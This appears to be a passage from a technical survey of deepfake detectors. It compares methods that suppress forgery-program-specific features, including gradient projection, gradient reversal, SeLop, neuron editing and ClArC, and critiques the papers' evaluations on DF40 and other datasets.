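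Elsewhere in the preprint, Wang and colleagues call a slight loss on the training type "expected", because suppression removes patterns that work only there. If both a small loss and no loss count as support, these tests cannot count against the hypothesis. Testing transfer to programs outside the training set is more informative, especially if the detector is compared with one in which the developer suppressed other directions that carry an equal share of the head's weights.

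### Adversarial training

Adversarial training pushes existing method information out of the features, which NSP does not do. The probe tries to identify the program, and the extractor tries to make the probe fail while still helping the head to separate real from fake. If $g_{\text{probe}}$ is the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to the features, the extractor receives

$$g - \lambda\, g_{\text{probe}},$$

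where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the opposition. Developers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features to the probe unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on its way back.

With a linear probe, this push lies in the span of the probe's columns, the same space from which S³ takes its subspace. The gradient is $g_{\text{probe}} = W(q - m)$, where $q$ lists the probe's probabilities and $m$ is the one-hot method label. If the earlier probe, with columns $(0, 2, 0)$, $(0, -1, 1)$ and $(0, -1, -1)$, assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to a fake from program 1, then $g_{\text{probe}} = (0, -1.2, 0)$. Training the extractor to minimise the probe's loss would increase the reading along axis 2 and make the program easier to recognise. The reversed gradient reduces that reading without changing the one along axis 1, where all three programs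 leave the same transferable cue. NSP would only weaken the detection loss's push along axis 2.

However, the extractor can raise the current probe's loss by swapping how it represents fakes from programs A and B, which leaves the programs just as distinct. The probe then learns the new arrangement, and this cycle can continue without converging. A developer should therefore evaluate the final features with a new probe trained on them.

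*Trident* (Kara, Dundar and Güdükbay, 2025) applies gradient reversal to deepfake detection. Its multi-layer probe classifies each image as real or as the output of one of the four FaceForensics++ programs. Including real images as a fifth class creates a conflict, because the extractor can make the probe fail on them by hiding the difference between real and fake. A second loss counteracts this. It compares three images of the same person, pulls together the features of two that are both real or both fake, and pushes away those of the third, which has the opposite label. *Trident* also blocks the head's gradient from reaching the extractor, which amounts to NSP with $\alpha = 1$ and the entire feature space as $S$.

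The plain network had an AUC of 0.736 when trained on fakes from two of the four programs, Deepfakes and NeuralTextures, and tested on all four. Adding the three-image loss raised the AUC to 0.751, and adding gradient reversal as well raised it to 0.965. If each program supplied equally many fakes, the AUC on the two unseen programs must have averaged at least 0.93 with gradient reversal, since the AUC on the other two cannot exceed 1. Gradient reversal helped much less when the detector was trained on all four programs and tested on DFD, a dataset from Google, where it raised the AUC from 0.844 to 0.867.

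These gains probably did not come from removing method information. In a two-dimensional plot, the features of the complete detector formed five distinct clusters, apparently one for each program and one for real images. If the features had not depended on the program, the fakes would have been mixed together, though Kara and colleagues regard the separation as a success. The adversarial loss may have helped in another way, such as by reducing overfitting.

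### SeLop

In *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduce SeLop, which learns the subspace from the detection loss, without a probe or method labels. They first took 100,000 CLIP feature vectors of image patches from each of five deepfake datasets and found that 32 of the 1,024 dimensions accounted for over 75% of the variance. They attribute most of this variance to content unrelated to forgery, such as identity and background, and argue that it leads detectors to learn spurious correlations.

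SeLop keeps CLIP's own weights frozen and adds a trainable matrix with 32 columns to each of the last 12 layers. A QR decomposition turns the columns into orthogonal unit vectors with the same span, which form a matrix $Q$. If the rows of $X$ are the layer's patch vectors, the next layer receives

$$X - XQQ^\top.$$

The network removes the subspace completely ($\alpha = 1$), both in training and in use. Training updates only the final classification layer and the 12 matrices of 1,024 by 32, which account for the 0.39 million trainable parameters that the paper reports. The classification layer reads CLIP's separate summary vector for the whole image. SeLop does not project this vector, so it can retain information from the patches in earlier layers.

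The only supervision is the real or fake label. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that this is enough to find the right subspace. If $Q$ contains shortcuts, removing them improves generalisation, and if it contains real forgery cues, removing them raises the loss, which drives $Q$ away from them. But a shortcut also predicts the label in the training data, so removing it raises the training loss too, and that loss doesn't measure performance on other datasets. The loss can favour removing content that confuses the classifier, such as identity when the real and fake videos show the same people, but it doesn't favour removing the trace of a training program. SeLop therefore probably addresses a different problem from S³.

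To test what the subspace contains, the researchers fixed $Q$, gave the network only the removed part $XQQ^\top$, and retrained the head. The AUC was about 0.54 on both versions of the Celeb-DF dataset, 0.62 on DFD and 0.66 on DFDC. They conclude that the subspace holds mainly content unrelated to forgery. But a random subspace of 32 dimensions might give an equally low AUC, and the frozen layers had never received inputs of this kind. The researchers report no result for this test on the training dataset, where a subspace of shortcuts should give a high AUC.

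After training on FaceForensics++, SeLop averaged an AUC of 0.902 for single frames from five other datasets, compared with 0.896 for ForAda and 0.886 for Effort. Its lead over ForAda was larger on DDL, a recent dataset meant to resemble real-world conditions, where SeLop scored 0.933 and ForAda scored 0.835. SeLop also averaged 0.909 on eight face-swapping programs from DF40, while the next best detector with a full set of results averaged 0.867.

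Training on a single program gave more uneven results. A SeLop detector trained only on Deepfakes reached an AUC of 0.980 on FaceSwap, compared with 0.549 for an older detector called CFM. On NeuralTextures, it reached only 0.637, below CFM's 0.750.

These results don't show that removing a subspace caused the improvement. SeLop raised CLIP's AUC on the second version of Celeb-DF from 0.763 to 0.901, but it also gave the network 0.39 million new parameters to train. Comparing SeLop with a module of the same size that adds something to the features, instead of removing a subspace, would separate the two effects. The AUC also depends on the choice of 32 directions and 12 layers, and fell to 0.819 with 36 directions and 16 layers. The researchers compared these settings on datasets that they also used to report their results.

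Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Deepfake Detection Based on Forgery-aware Layer Masking and Multi-artifact Subspace Decomposition*, question whether a detector should suppress the differences between forgeries. They argue that when all forgery traces share one feature space, the network relies on the few that are easiest to learn. Like Effort, their detector freezes the leading SVD terms of CLIP-style pretrained weights, but it does so only in selected layers and divides the remaining terms into several trainable subspaces. A constraint keeps these subspaces orthogonal so that each can learn a different kind of trace.

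## Suppressing the subspace in a trained classifier

NSP, gradient reversal and SeLop all involve training at least part of the network. Wang and colleagues designed Neuron Activation Editing (NAE) for developers who want to leave a finished detector's weights unchanged. NAE uses the method-sensitive subspace to select neurons in one late layer and reduces their activations whenever the detector processes an image.

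### From neurons to the score

The neurons are the numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that enter the chosen layer. If that layer is linear and only linear operations follow it, each neuron adds a fixed vector $\ell_i$ to the feature vector, multiplied by its activation $a_i$:

$$z = a_1 \ell_1 + \dots + a_n \ell_n + \text{constant}.$$

The detector's score is then

$$h \cdot z + b = (h \cdot \ell_1)\, a_1 + \dots + (h \cdot \ell_n)\, a_n + \text{constant},$$

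so halving a neuron's activation halves its contribution to the score. In a convolutional network such as Xception, each neuron is a channel with an activation at every position in the image. The network averages over the positions, which is also a linear operation.

This is only an approximation, because the standard designs of Xception and EfficientNet-B4 normalise the layer's output and apply a non-linear function before averaging. The normalisation multiplies each feature by its own factor, but Wang and colleagues take the vectors $\ell_i$ directly from the layer's weights, without these factors. A developer could easily include them. The non-linear function is harder to account for because its effect differs from image to image.

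### Scores and selection

Each neuron gets two scores. The decision score measures how closely the neuron's vector lines up with the head's weights:

$$s_i^{\text{dec}} = \frac{|\ell_i \cdot h|}{|\ell_i|\,|h|}.$$

It is 1 if the two vectors lie on the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. The method score adds up the neuron's components along the $r$ directions of the subspace, weighted by their singular values:

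$$s_i^{\text{met}} = \sigma_1 |u_1 \cdot \ell_i| + \dots + \sigma_r |u_r \cdot \ell_i|.$$

Because Wang and colleagues use $r = 1$ for NAE, $\sigma_1$ multiplies every neuron's score equally and has no effect on the ranking.

NAE selects the neurons whose decision score is above the median and whose method score is in the top fraction $\rho$. The idea is to spare neurons that identify the program but hardly affect the decision. It then replaces the activation of each selected neuron with

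$$a_i' = (1 - \alpha)\, a_i.$$

Wang and colleagues define the top fraction over all neurons but later apply it only to neurons with above-median decision scores. Xception has 1,536 neurons in the chosen layer. With $\rho = 1/4$, NAE can select up to 384 of them under the definition, but exactly 192 under the later description.

They tried values of $\rho$ from 1/128 to 1, and those between 1/4 and 1/2 worked best. Performance rose steadily with $\alpha$, so they recommend $\alpha = 1$, which switches the selected neurons off completely. As with the rank for NSP, they compared these settings on forgery types that they also used to test the finished method.

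Wang and colleagues call NAE training-free, but this is true only of the detector. A developer still needs fakes labeled by method and must train a probe on them, which takes only seconds. The edit adds about 0.1 milliseconds per image, but a developer can avoid this delay by multiplying $\ell_i$ by $1 - \alpha$ once in the stored weights, which has the same effect as turning down $a_i$ for every image.

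### Choosing the layer

Wang and colleagues use three principles to choose the layer. Its output must have the same dimension as the final feature vector, since otherwise the dot products with $h$ and $u_1$ would be undefined. It should be close to the head, so that few non-linear operations separate the two. No information should be able to bypass it. The table shows their choices.

| Network | Layer | Neurons | Dimension of $z$ | Way around the edit? |
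|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Last pointwise convolution | 1,536 | 2,048 | No |
| ResNet50 | Downsampling convolution on a skip branch | 1,024 | 2,048 | Yes |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Last convolution before averaging | 448 | 1,792 | No |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Second layer of the last block's MLP | 3,072 | 768 | Yes |

ResNet50 consists of blocks with two branches. The main branch transforms the block's input through several convolutions, the skip branch passes it on with little or no change, and the block adds the two results. NAE edits only the input to the convolution on the skip branch. The main branch receives the same 1,024 channels unedited, so method information can still reach the block's output through it.

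Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that NAE has less effect on ResNet50 than on Xception. The layer's position may also contribute to this difference. They place the layer in the network's last block, but the only convolution in the standard ResNet50 that turns 1,024 channels into 2,048 is in the third block from the end. The linear approximation ignores the two complete blocks that follow it.

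CLIP has a similar bypass. Each of its blocks contains a small two-layer network, the MLP, and adds the MLP's output to what the earlier layers produced. NAE can therefore reduce what the last MLP contributes, but not the method information from earlier layers.

Wang and colleagues checked the choice of block for CLIP by applying NAE to the output of each of its 12 blocks in turn, with $\rho = 1/4$ and $\alpha = 1$. They used detectors trained on reenactment and averaged the AUC over all four types of forgery. Blocks 2 to 4 gave the worst results and block 1 slightly better ones. The benefit became clear from block 8 on, and blocks 11 and 12 gave the highest and most stable AUC.

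This provides limited support for editing late in the network. Wang and colleagues explain that the weights of the head and the probe don't match the features in early blocks, so NAE selects neurons there almost at random. A probe trained on an early block's own features might select better ones. The experiment also doesn't directly test the final method's choice to edit the 3,072 neurons inside the last MLP, because it edited the blocks' outputs instead.

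### Neurons with large weights

The decision score divides by the length of $\ell_i$, but the method score does not. The table shows how this affects three invented neurons, with $h = (1, 1)$, the first axis as the method direction and $\sigma_1 = 1$.

| Neuron's vector $\ell_i$ | Decision score | Method score | Share of squared length along the method direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 0.99 | 6 | 36% |
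| (3, 0) | 0.71 | 3 | 100% |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.99 | 0.3 | 36% |

The method score ranks (6, 8) above (3, 0), although (3, 0) affects only the method direction. The decision score ranks (6, 8) and (0.3, 0.4) equally, although the first changes the detector's score 20 times as much for the same activation.

One reason to leave the method score unnormalised is that a neuron with a large vector adds more of the method trace for a given activation. But the amount it adds also depends on the size of the activation, which the score ignores. In Xception, doubling the weights that produce a neuron's activation and halving its vector $\ell_i$ would leave every prediction unchanged but halve its method score. Multiplying both $|h \cdot \ell_i|$ and $|u_1 \cdot \ell_i|$ by the standard deviation of $a_i$ over a set of images would avoid this problem. The two scores would then measure how much the neuron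 typically changes the decision and the reading along the method direction.

### Turning down neurons compared with projection

Switching off a neuron removes everything it adds to the feature vector. If a neuron with an activation of 1 adds (6, 8) and the first axis is the method direction, NAE with $\alpha = 1$ removes both components. Projection would remove only the 6, leaving the 8, which might be evidence of blending or some other transferable cue.

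NAE also leaves the method information that comes from neurons it did not select. This can strengthen the trace, because neurons often partly cancel each other. Suppose a fake activates a second neuron that adds (−5, 1), so the two together give (1, 9). If NAE switches off only the first neuron, the result is (−5, 1). The reading along the method direction goes from 1 to −5, and the useful part falls from 9 to 1. Projection would give (0, 9).

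Wang and colleagues plotted the features of a detector trained on entirely synthetic faces before and after NAE. The clusters for the different programs became much weaker but did not disappear, which is consistent with partial removal.

A developer who wants to suppress $u_1$ without retraining could project it out of the final features. If the old head is kept, this only requires changing $h$, so it takes no more work than NAE. Wang and colleagues do not report how well this works, so their results don't show whether selecting neurons has any advantage over projection. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be another useful comparison, since switching off part of a layer might help an overfitted detector regardless of which part.

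### Shifts in the score

The edit changes a detector's score by

$$-\alpha \sum_{i \in I} (h \cdot \ell_i)\, a_i,$$

where $I$ is the set of selected neurons. This sum need not average zero. Suppose real images score about −1 and fakes about 1, and the detector calls an image fake if its score is above 0. If the selected neurons add 2 to every score, switching them off moves real images to −3 and fakes to −1. The order of the images is the same as before, so the AUC does not change, but the detector now calls every fake real.

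Wang and colleagues report only AUC, so it is unknown how far NAE shifts the scores in practice. A developer could choose a new cut-off after the edit, or move each selected activation towards its average $\bar a_i$ instead of towards zero:

$$a_i' = a_i - \alpha (a_i - \bar a_i).$$

Under the linear approximation, this does not change the average score over the images used to compute $\bar a_i$. The scores of real and fake images may still shift in opposite directions, so it would be sensible to check the cut-off in either case.

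### Projecting out a known artefact

An older technique for trained classifiers, Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), uses projection and deals with the shift explicitly. Anders, Weber and colleagues introduced it in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the examiner's body language, and the researchers use the name for classifiers that rely on accidental cues such as watermarks.

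P-ClArC needs examples with and without the artefact. It trains a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to tell the two groups apart from their features at some layer, and takes the direction $v$ of its weights. It then replaces each feature vector with

$$z' = z - v v^\top (z - z_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $z_{\text{clean}}$ is the mean of the examples without the artefact. This is centred projection with one direction and $\alpha = 1$, except that it measures from the clean mean and not from the mean of all images.

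Suppose clean images have a reading of 1 along $v$, watermarked images have a reading of 5, and the head's weight along $v$ is 2. P-ClArC sets every reading to 1. Clean images keep their scores, while the scores of watermarked images fall by 8, the amount the watermark had added.

In a deepfake detector, real images could serve as the clean examples for the reference point. If these images vary little along $v$, their scores would stay about the same, so the edit would cause few new false alarms. The detector would lose the evidence that came from the trace in fakes, and some fakes might drop below the cut-off.

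Anders and colleagues assume that every other concept lies in directions at right angles to $v$, and they call this a strong assumption. If the artefact's direction overlaps with a useful cue, projection damages the cue in every image, including those without the artefact.

The examples for finding $v$ should all come from one class. Delzer and Bender explain that $v$ would otherwise also contain the difference between the classes, because the artefact is more common in one of them. Training the S³ probe only on fakes has the same purpose.

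Later work on P-ClArC replaced the weights of the support vector machine with the covariance between the features and the artefact label, divided by the variance of the label. For a label of 0 or 1, this equals the difference between the two groups' means, which is also the direction that mean projection removes. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, this direction usually gave better results than the classifier's weights. This is indirect evidence that S³ might do better with differences between means than with its uncorrected probe weights.

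### Penalising sensitivity to the artefact

RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the features as they are and fine-tunes the classifier to ignore the artefact. It uses the same direction $v$ and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \left( \nabla_z \text{score} \cdot v \right)^2.$$

The gradient $\nabla_z \text{score}$ gives the change in the score for a small change in each feature, so its dot product with $v$ measures how strongly the classifier responds to the artefact. In the general form, the score is a weighted sum of the class outputs. Setting a class's weight to zero exempts that class from the correction, which is useful if a cue is misleading for one class but valid for another.

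If $z$ is the final feature vector, the gradient is $h$, and the penalty becomes $\lambda (h \cdot v)^2$. For $h = (1, -2, 0.5)$ and $v$ along the second axis, the penalty is $4\lambda$, and fine-tuning would shrink the −2 towards zero. The penalty therefore acts on the head's use of the shortcut, which NSP does not constrain. At an earlier layer, the gradient depends on the image, and the penalty applies to all the later layers together.

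The direction $v$ can become outdated during fine-tuning. Delzer and Bender warn that the layers before a P-ClArC projection must stay frozen, since the network could otherwise learn to represent the artefact along a new direction. The same risk would apply to RR-ClArC if the earlier layers kept training while $v$ stayed fixed.

### A comparison of correction methods

In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three other methods on five datasets. They chose conditions that make shortcuts hard to correct, with few training images and very few exceptions to the misleading pattern, but none of their tasks involves deepfakes.

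| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small red square bright or dark? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

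Every dataset except Follicles has two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class have the cue and 98% of those in the other class lack it. In the asymmetric version, the cue is present in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each rare combination of class and cue has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images and keeps its natural imbalance.

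They trained one ResNet-18 classifier on each dataset version and applied every correction method to that classifier.

- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains the last layer on a small set with equally many images from each combination of class and cue.
- **Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO)** gives more weight during training to the combinations on which the classifier does worst.
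- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** generates altered versions of the training images that change the classifier's decision. A human expert, or a model standing in for one, judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

The table gives the uncorrected classifier's accuracy on test images in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, then the change in percentage points after each correction. The true cue labels were available for every correction except CFKD, which doesn't need them. The last row is the mean of the rows above.

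| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
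| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Mean | 64.7 | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |

P-ClArC improved the classifier on every dataset, but its lead over Group DRO comes almost entirely from Squares and the symmetric version of Smiling. The lead also disappears on the combination where each classifier did worst. Accuracy on that combination, averaged over the nine rows, was 22% without correction, 48% for both P-ClArC and Group DRO, 61% for RR-ClArC and 63% for CFKD. RR-ClArC was usually better than P-ClArC, though it made the classifier slightly worse on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17.

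CFKD had the best average accuracy in six of the nine rows, but the comparison favours it because the model that stood in for the human expert had been trained on a balanced version of the data, which the other methods were not given. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. DFR was at a disadvantage on every dataset except Follicles, because Delzer and Bender reused 32 of the training images, whereas its inventors recommend using images the classifier was not trained on. In most cases the classifier already got all 32 right, so it had little left to learn from them. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it came second.

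The study tested P-ClArC with up to 25 epochs of fine-tuning after the projection, so it is poor evidence about projection without retraining. Anders and colleagues had proposed that version, which would be the closest equivalent to NAE.

To find where to intervene, Delzer and Bender tried P-ClArC at 13 positions, from the input image to the last layers, and computed a new direction for each. On Squares, it worked best directly after the first convolution. On Blond, it worked best at the fourth position in the symmetric version and the sixth in the asymmetric one, and the last few positions were among the worst. On CLIP, NAE worked better in late layers, but Wang and colleagues did not compute new directions for the early ones. Forgery traces are often fine pixel patterns, so suppressing them earlier in a detector may be worth trying.

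### Unreliable tuning

For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the highest average accuracy over the four combinations in the validation images. With only two images for a rare combination, one image changes that combination's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average by 12.5. A search over many settings can therefore easily pick one that classifies both images correctly by luck.

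The search repeatedly chose settings that did not give the highest test accuracy. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric version of Blond, validation accuracy was highest at the first position, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On Follicles, the search chose a direction from a support vector machine, which gave a test accuracy of 76.6%. The difference between means would have given 81.1% with otherwise identical settings.

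RR-ClArC was affected most, because it has more settings and small changes to them had large effects. The search covered values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 million, and some runs took more than 200 epochs. Group DRO and DFR have few settings to choose from, so there was less chance of choosing one that scored well by luck.

The researchers also repeated the comparison with cue labels guessed by grouping images according to which parts of the network had influenced the decision. The grouping failed completely on four of the nine dataset versions, and on another, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare combination belonged there. On Squares, the guessed labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy rose from 79.6% with true labels to 86.8% with guessed ones on the symmetric version, and P-ClArC's fell from 85.2% to 76.2% on the asymmetric one. Differences of several points in a single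 row of the table may therefore be due to chance.

Developers of deepfake detectors can use method labels instead of guessing which images contain a cue, but their data lack one combination of class and method, because no real image comes from a forgery program. Delzer and Bender point out that Group DRO and DFR need examples of every combination. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need only one class that contains images both with and without the cue. Fakes meet this condition, since some come from a given program and others do not.

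Tuning on held-out programs would also be more reliable than it was in this study. Wang and colleagues set aside 200 validation fakes per program, so one misclassified fake changes a program's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The small number of programs limits reliability more. Their face-swapping set has only nine, and settings that work for those nine may not work for a new program.

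## Results on unseen forgery methods

Wang and colleagues tested NSP and NAE by training detectors on one category of forgery and measuring their AUC on the other categories, which were all made with programs the detectors had not seen. NSP improved AUC modestly in most of these tests. NAE produced very large improvements in two tests, both with the same Xception detector, and had little effect in the rest.

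### The test on DF40

Wang and colleagues used 32 of DF40's 40 forgery methods: nine for face swapping, twelve for reenactment, ten for entire face synthesis and one, e4e, for face editing. They trained detectors on each of the first three categories separately and tested every detector on all four.

Each program has 1,000 pairs for training, 200 for validation and 400 for testing. A pair is a fake and its source image. The face-swapping test therefore has 3,600 fakes, and the editing test has 400. All the real images come from FaceForensics++, and no video supplies both training and test images.

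Pairing each fake with its source video in the training set already protects a detector against some shortcuts. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026), which introduced GenD, compared 20 training sets paired this way with 20 that contained none of the fakes' source videos. Detectors trained on paired data overfitted more slowly and did better on validation videos from other datasets. A fake and its source share the same background, so a detector can't use the background to tell them apart. It can still use traces of the forgery program, which S³ is meant to suppress.

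### Results for Xception

The table gives the AUC of Xception without suppression, with each part of S³, and with both.

| Trained on | Suppression | Swapping | Reenactment | Synthesis | Editing (e4e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | None | 0.983 | 0.871 | 0.862 | 0.980 |
| | NSP | 0.986 | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.969 |
| | NAE | 0.984 | 0.871 | 0.861 | 0.982 |
| | Both | 0.986 | 0.906 | 0.884 | 0.968 |
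| Reenactment | None | 0.862 | 0.998 | 0.677 | 0.377 |
| | NSP | 0.869 | 0.997 | 0.761 | 0.674 |
| | NAE | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.837 | 0.907 |
| | Both | 0.846 | 0.992 | 0.740 | 0.764 |
| Synthesis | None | 0.770 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| | NSP | 0.802 | 0.835 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| | NAE | 0.767 | 0.829 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| | Both | 0.797 | 0.835 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

NAE improved results most when the detector was trained on reenactment. When this detector was tested on editing, NAE reduced the share of wrongly ranked image pairs from 62% to 9%. Wang and colleagues call this a 140% gain, but that percentage means little because the original detector did worse than chance, and random guessing would be a 32% gain by the same measure.

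For detectors trained on swapping or synthesis, NSP raised five of the six scores on other categories by 0.008 to 0.036. The sixth, the swap-trained detector's score on e4e, fell from 0.980 to 0.969. With 400 pairs, each of these two values has a standard error of at least 0.005, so the drop may be due to chance. NAE changed none of the six scores by more than 0.008.

Combining NSP and NAE can make detection worse. For the detector trained on reenactment, adding NSP to NAE lowered the AUC on editing from 0.907 to 0.764. The combination also did worse on synthesis than either part alone, and worse on swapping than no suppression. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two parts suppress overlapping directions and so remove too much. Alternatively, NSP may change the features enough for NAE's probe to find a different leading direction, one that contains more of the transferable cues. Comparing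 the leading directions before and after NSP would help distinguish these explanations.

### Results for other networks

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with ResNet50, EfficientNet-B4 and CLIP. The table compares these three networks with Xception after training on reenactment. Xception improved the most.

| Network | Synthesis: none | NSP | NAE | Editing: none | NSP | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
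| Xception | 0.677 | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.377 | 0.674 | 0.907 |
| ResNet50 | 0.677 | 0.760 | 0.700 | 0.403 | 0.605 | 0.406 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.599 | 0.629 | 0.627 | 0.718 | 0.746 | 0.717 |
| CLIP | 0.715 | 0.724 | 0.717 | 0.671 | 0.699 | 0.687 |

NAE's large gains on Xception did not recur with ResNet50, CLIP or EfficientNet-B4. ResNet50 started almost as low as Xception on editing forgeries, so it had about as much room to improve, but NAE raised its AUC by only 0.004. In ResNet50 and CLIP, information can bypass the edited neurons, which may explain part of the difference. This doesn't explain the result for EfficientNet-B4, which has no such bypass.

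Training four networks on each of three training sets and testing them on the three other categories gives 36 cross-category scores. NAE raised 24 of them, lowered ten and left two unchanged, for an average gain of 0.023. Two Xception scores, on synthesis and editing after training on reenactment, account for 82% of the total gain. The other 34 scores rose by an average of 0.004.

Those two scores also come from the same edited network, so they are not independent successes. Perhaps a few neurons in that network happened to carry a cue that misled it badly on both categories. Training Xception on reenactment several more times would show whether this happens regularly. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Yermakov and colleagues, by contrast, trained GenD with five different random seeds and averaged the results.

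NSP's gains are more consistent. With e4e left out, NSP raised 21 of 24 cross-category scores, and the average change was 0.021. Each comparison is between two separately trained networks, one with NSP and one without, so some of the differences will be due to chance. However, in eleven of the twelve pairs, the network with NSP had the higher average on the two remaining categories. If NSP made no difference and the pairs were independent, a result at least this favourable to NSP would occur about 0.3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the NSP networks transfer better, though the choice of settings, discussed below, may have helped them.

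For two of these networks, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B4 trained on reenactment, the combination also gave higher scores than either part alone on both synthesis and editing. A developer would therefore need to test the combination on each network.

### Comparison with other detectors

S³ does not beat every published detector in the comparison. After training on reenactment, FreqNet, which analyses image frequencies, averaged an AUC of 0.870 over the four categories, compared with 0.825 for Xception with NSP and 0.904 for Xception with NAE. FreqNet beat NSP on e4e, where it scored 0.922, but NSP did better on the other three categories.

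SRM, a detector that looks for high-frequency noise, averaged 0.917 after training on synthesis, compared with 0.909 for NSP and 0.897 for NAE. Its lead comes from reenactment, where it scored 0.888 and NSP scored 0.835.

The choice of network can matter as much as suppression. After training on swapping, an unmodified EfficientNet-B4 averaged 0.937, about the same as Xception with NSP. Adding NSP to EfficientNet-B4 raised the average to 0.945. After training on synthesis, EfficientNet-B4 with NSP averaged 0.929, better than SRM. A fair test of suppression would therefore apply it to the best available network.

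Wang and colleagues do not include Effort, ForAda or GenD in their experiments, although they discuss Effort as related work. These three are among the best recent detectors on other datasets, so it is unknown whether S³ improves on the state of the art.

S³ needs little memory or time, however. NSP needs no more graphics memory than ordinary Xception training (12.3 GB), and training NAE's probe takes 1.7 GB. SRM and another detector, UCF, needed more than 24 GB at the same batch size. Xception takes 5.57 milliseconds per image, 5.64 with NSP and 5.69 with NAE, whereas SpecXNet takes 51.7. The small delay for NSP should be avoidable, because NSP affects only training and a developer can discard the probe afterwards.

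### How the settings were chosen

Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for NSP the same way they chose the rank $r$, by training on swapping and testing on synthesis, and $\alpha = 0.7$ worked best. When they repeated the search for both $r$ and $\alpha$ with all three training sets and averaged over all four test categories, the best values were generally around $r = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

Surprisingly, NSP's benefit depends little on how strong the suppression is. Even an $\alpha$ of 0.1, which keeps 90% of the gradient's component in the subspace, improved on the baseline, and results were similar up to 0.9. After training on reenactment, every tested combination of $r$ and $\alpha$ raised the average AUC by at least 0.064, about two thirds of the 0.097 gain in the main results.

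This could mean that a little suppression is enough. But some of the gain might come from NSP's alternating training schedule, if the baseline did not also use it. A run with the full schedule and $\alpha = 0$ would show how much the schedule contributes.

Wang and colleagues justify their choice of $\alpha$ and $\rho$ (which sets how many neurons to edit) for NAE with results from a detector trained on reenactment and tested on synthesis. Xception with NAE later improved from 0.677 to 0.837 on this same test. The researchers describe a separate validation set but do not say that they used it to choose any settings. Validation fakes from the training category would also have been a poor guide to performance on other categories.

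Tuning on the test categories tends to exaggerate gains, but it is very unlikely to explain the largest ones. Even light suppression with NAE sharply improved the detector trained on reenactment, and the best range for $\rho$ was the same for all three training sets. The changes of a few thousandths on the other networks are much less certain.

*R²M* (2025), a paper on merging specialised detectors, chose its settings more carefully in its experiments on DF40. It describes the benchmark as having three protocols. The first changes the forgery programs but keeps the source of the footage, the second changes the source but keeps the forgery category, and the third changes both. *R²M* chose its settings using validation data from the first protocol only, then kept them fixed for the other two.

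### One program for all of face editing

Wang and colleagues average over categories, so e4e counts as much as all twelve reenactment programs together. For Xception trained on reenactment, NAE raised the average over the four categories from 0.729 to 0.904, and three quarters of that gain came from e4e.

A fairer average weights each of the 20 programs outside the training category equally. If all tests use comparable real images, this average can be calculated from the category scores, and the AUC is 0.745 without suppression, 0.805 with NSP and 0.858 with NAE. The gains are smaller than in the original averages but still substantial.

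Sampling error cannot explain the gain on e4e. If $A$ is the AUC and there are $n$ real and $n$ fake images, a common approximation of the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{A(1-A) + (n-1)\left(Q_1 + Q_2 - 2A^2\right)},$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Here $Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random fakes both score above the same real image, and $Q_2$ the chance that one fake scores above two real images. For $A = 0.9$ and $n = 400$, the standard error is 0.011.

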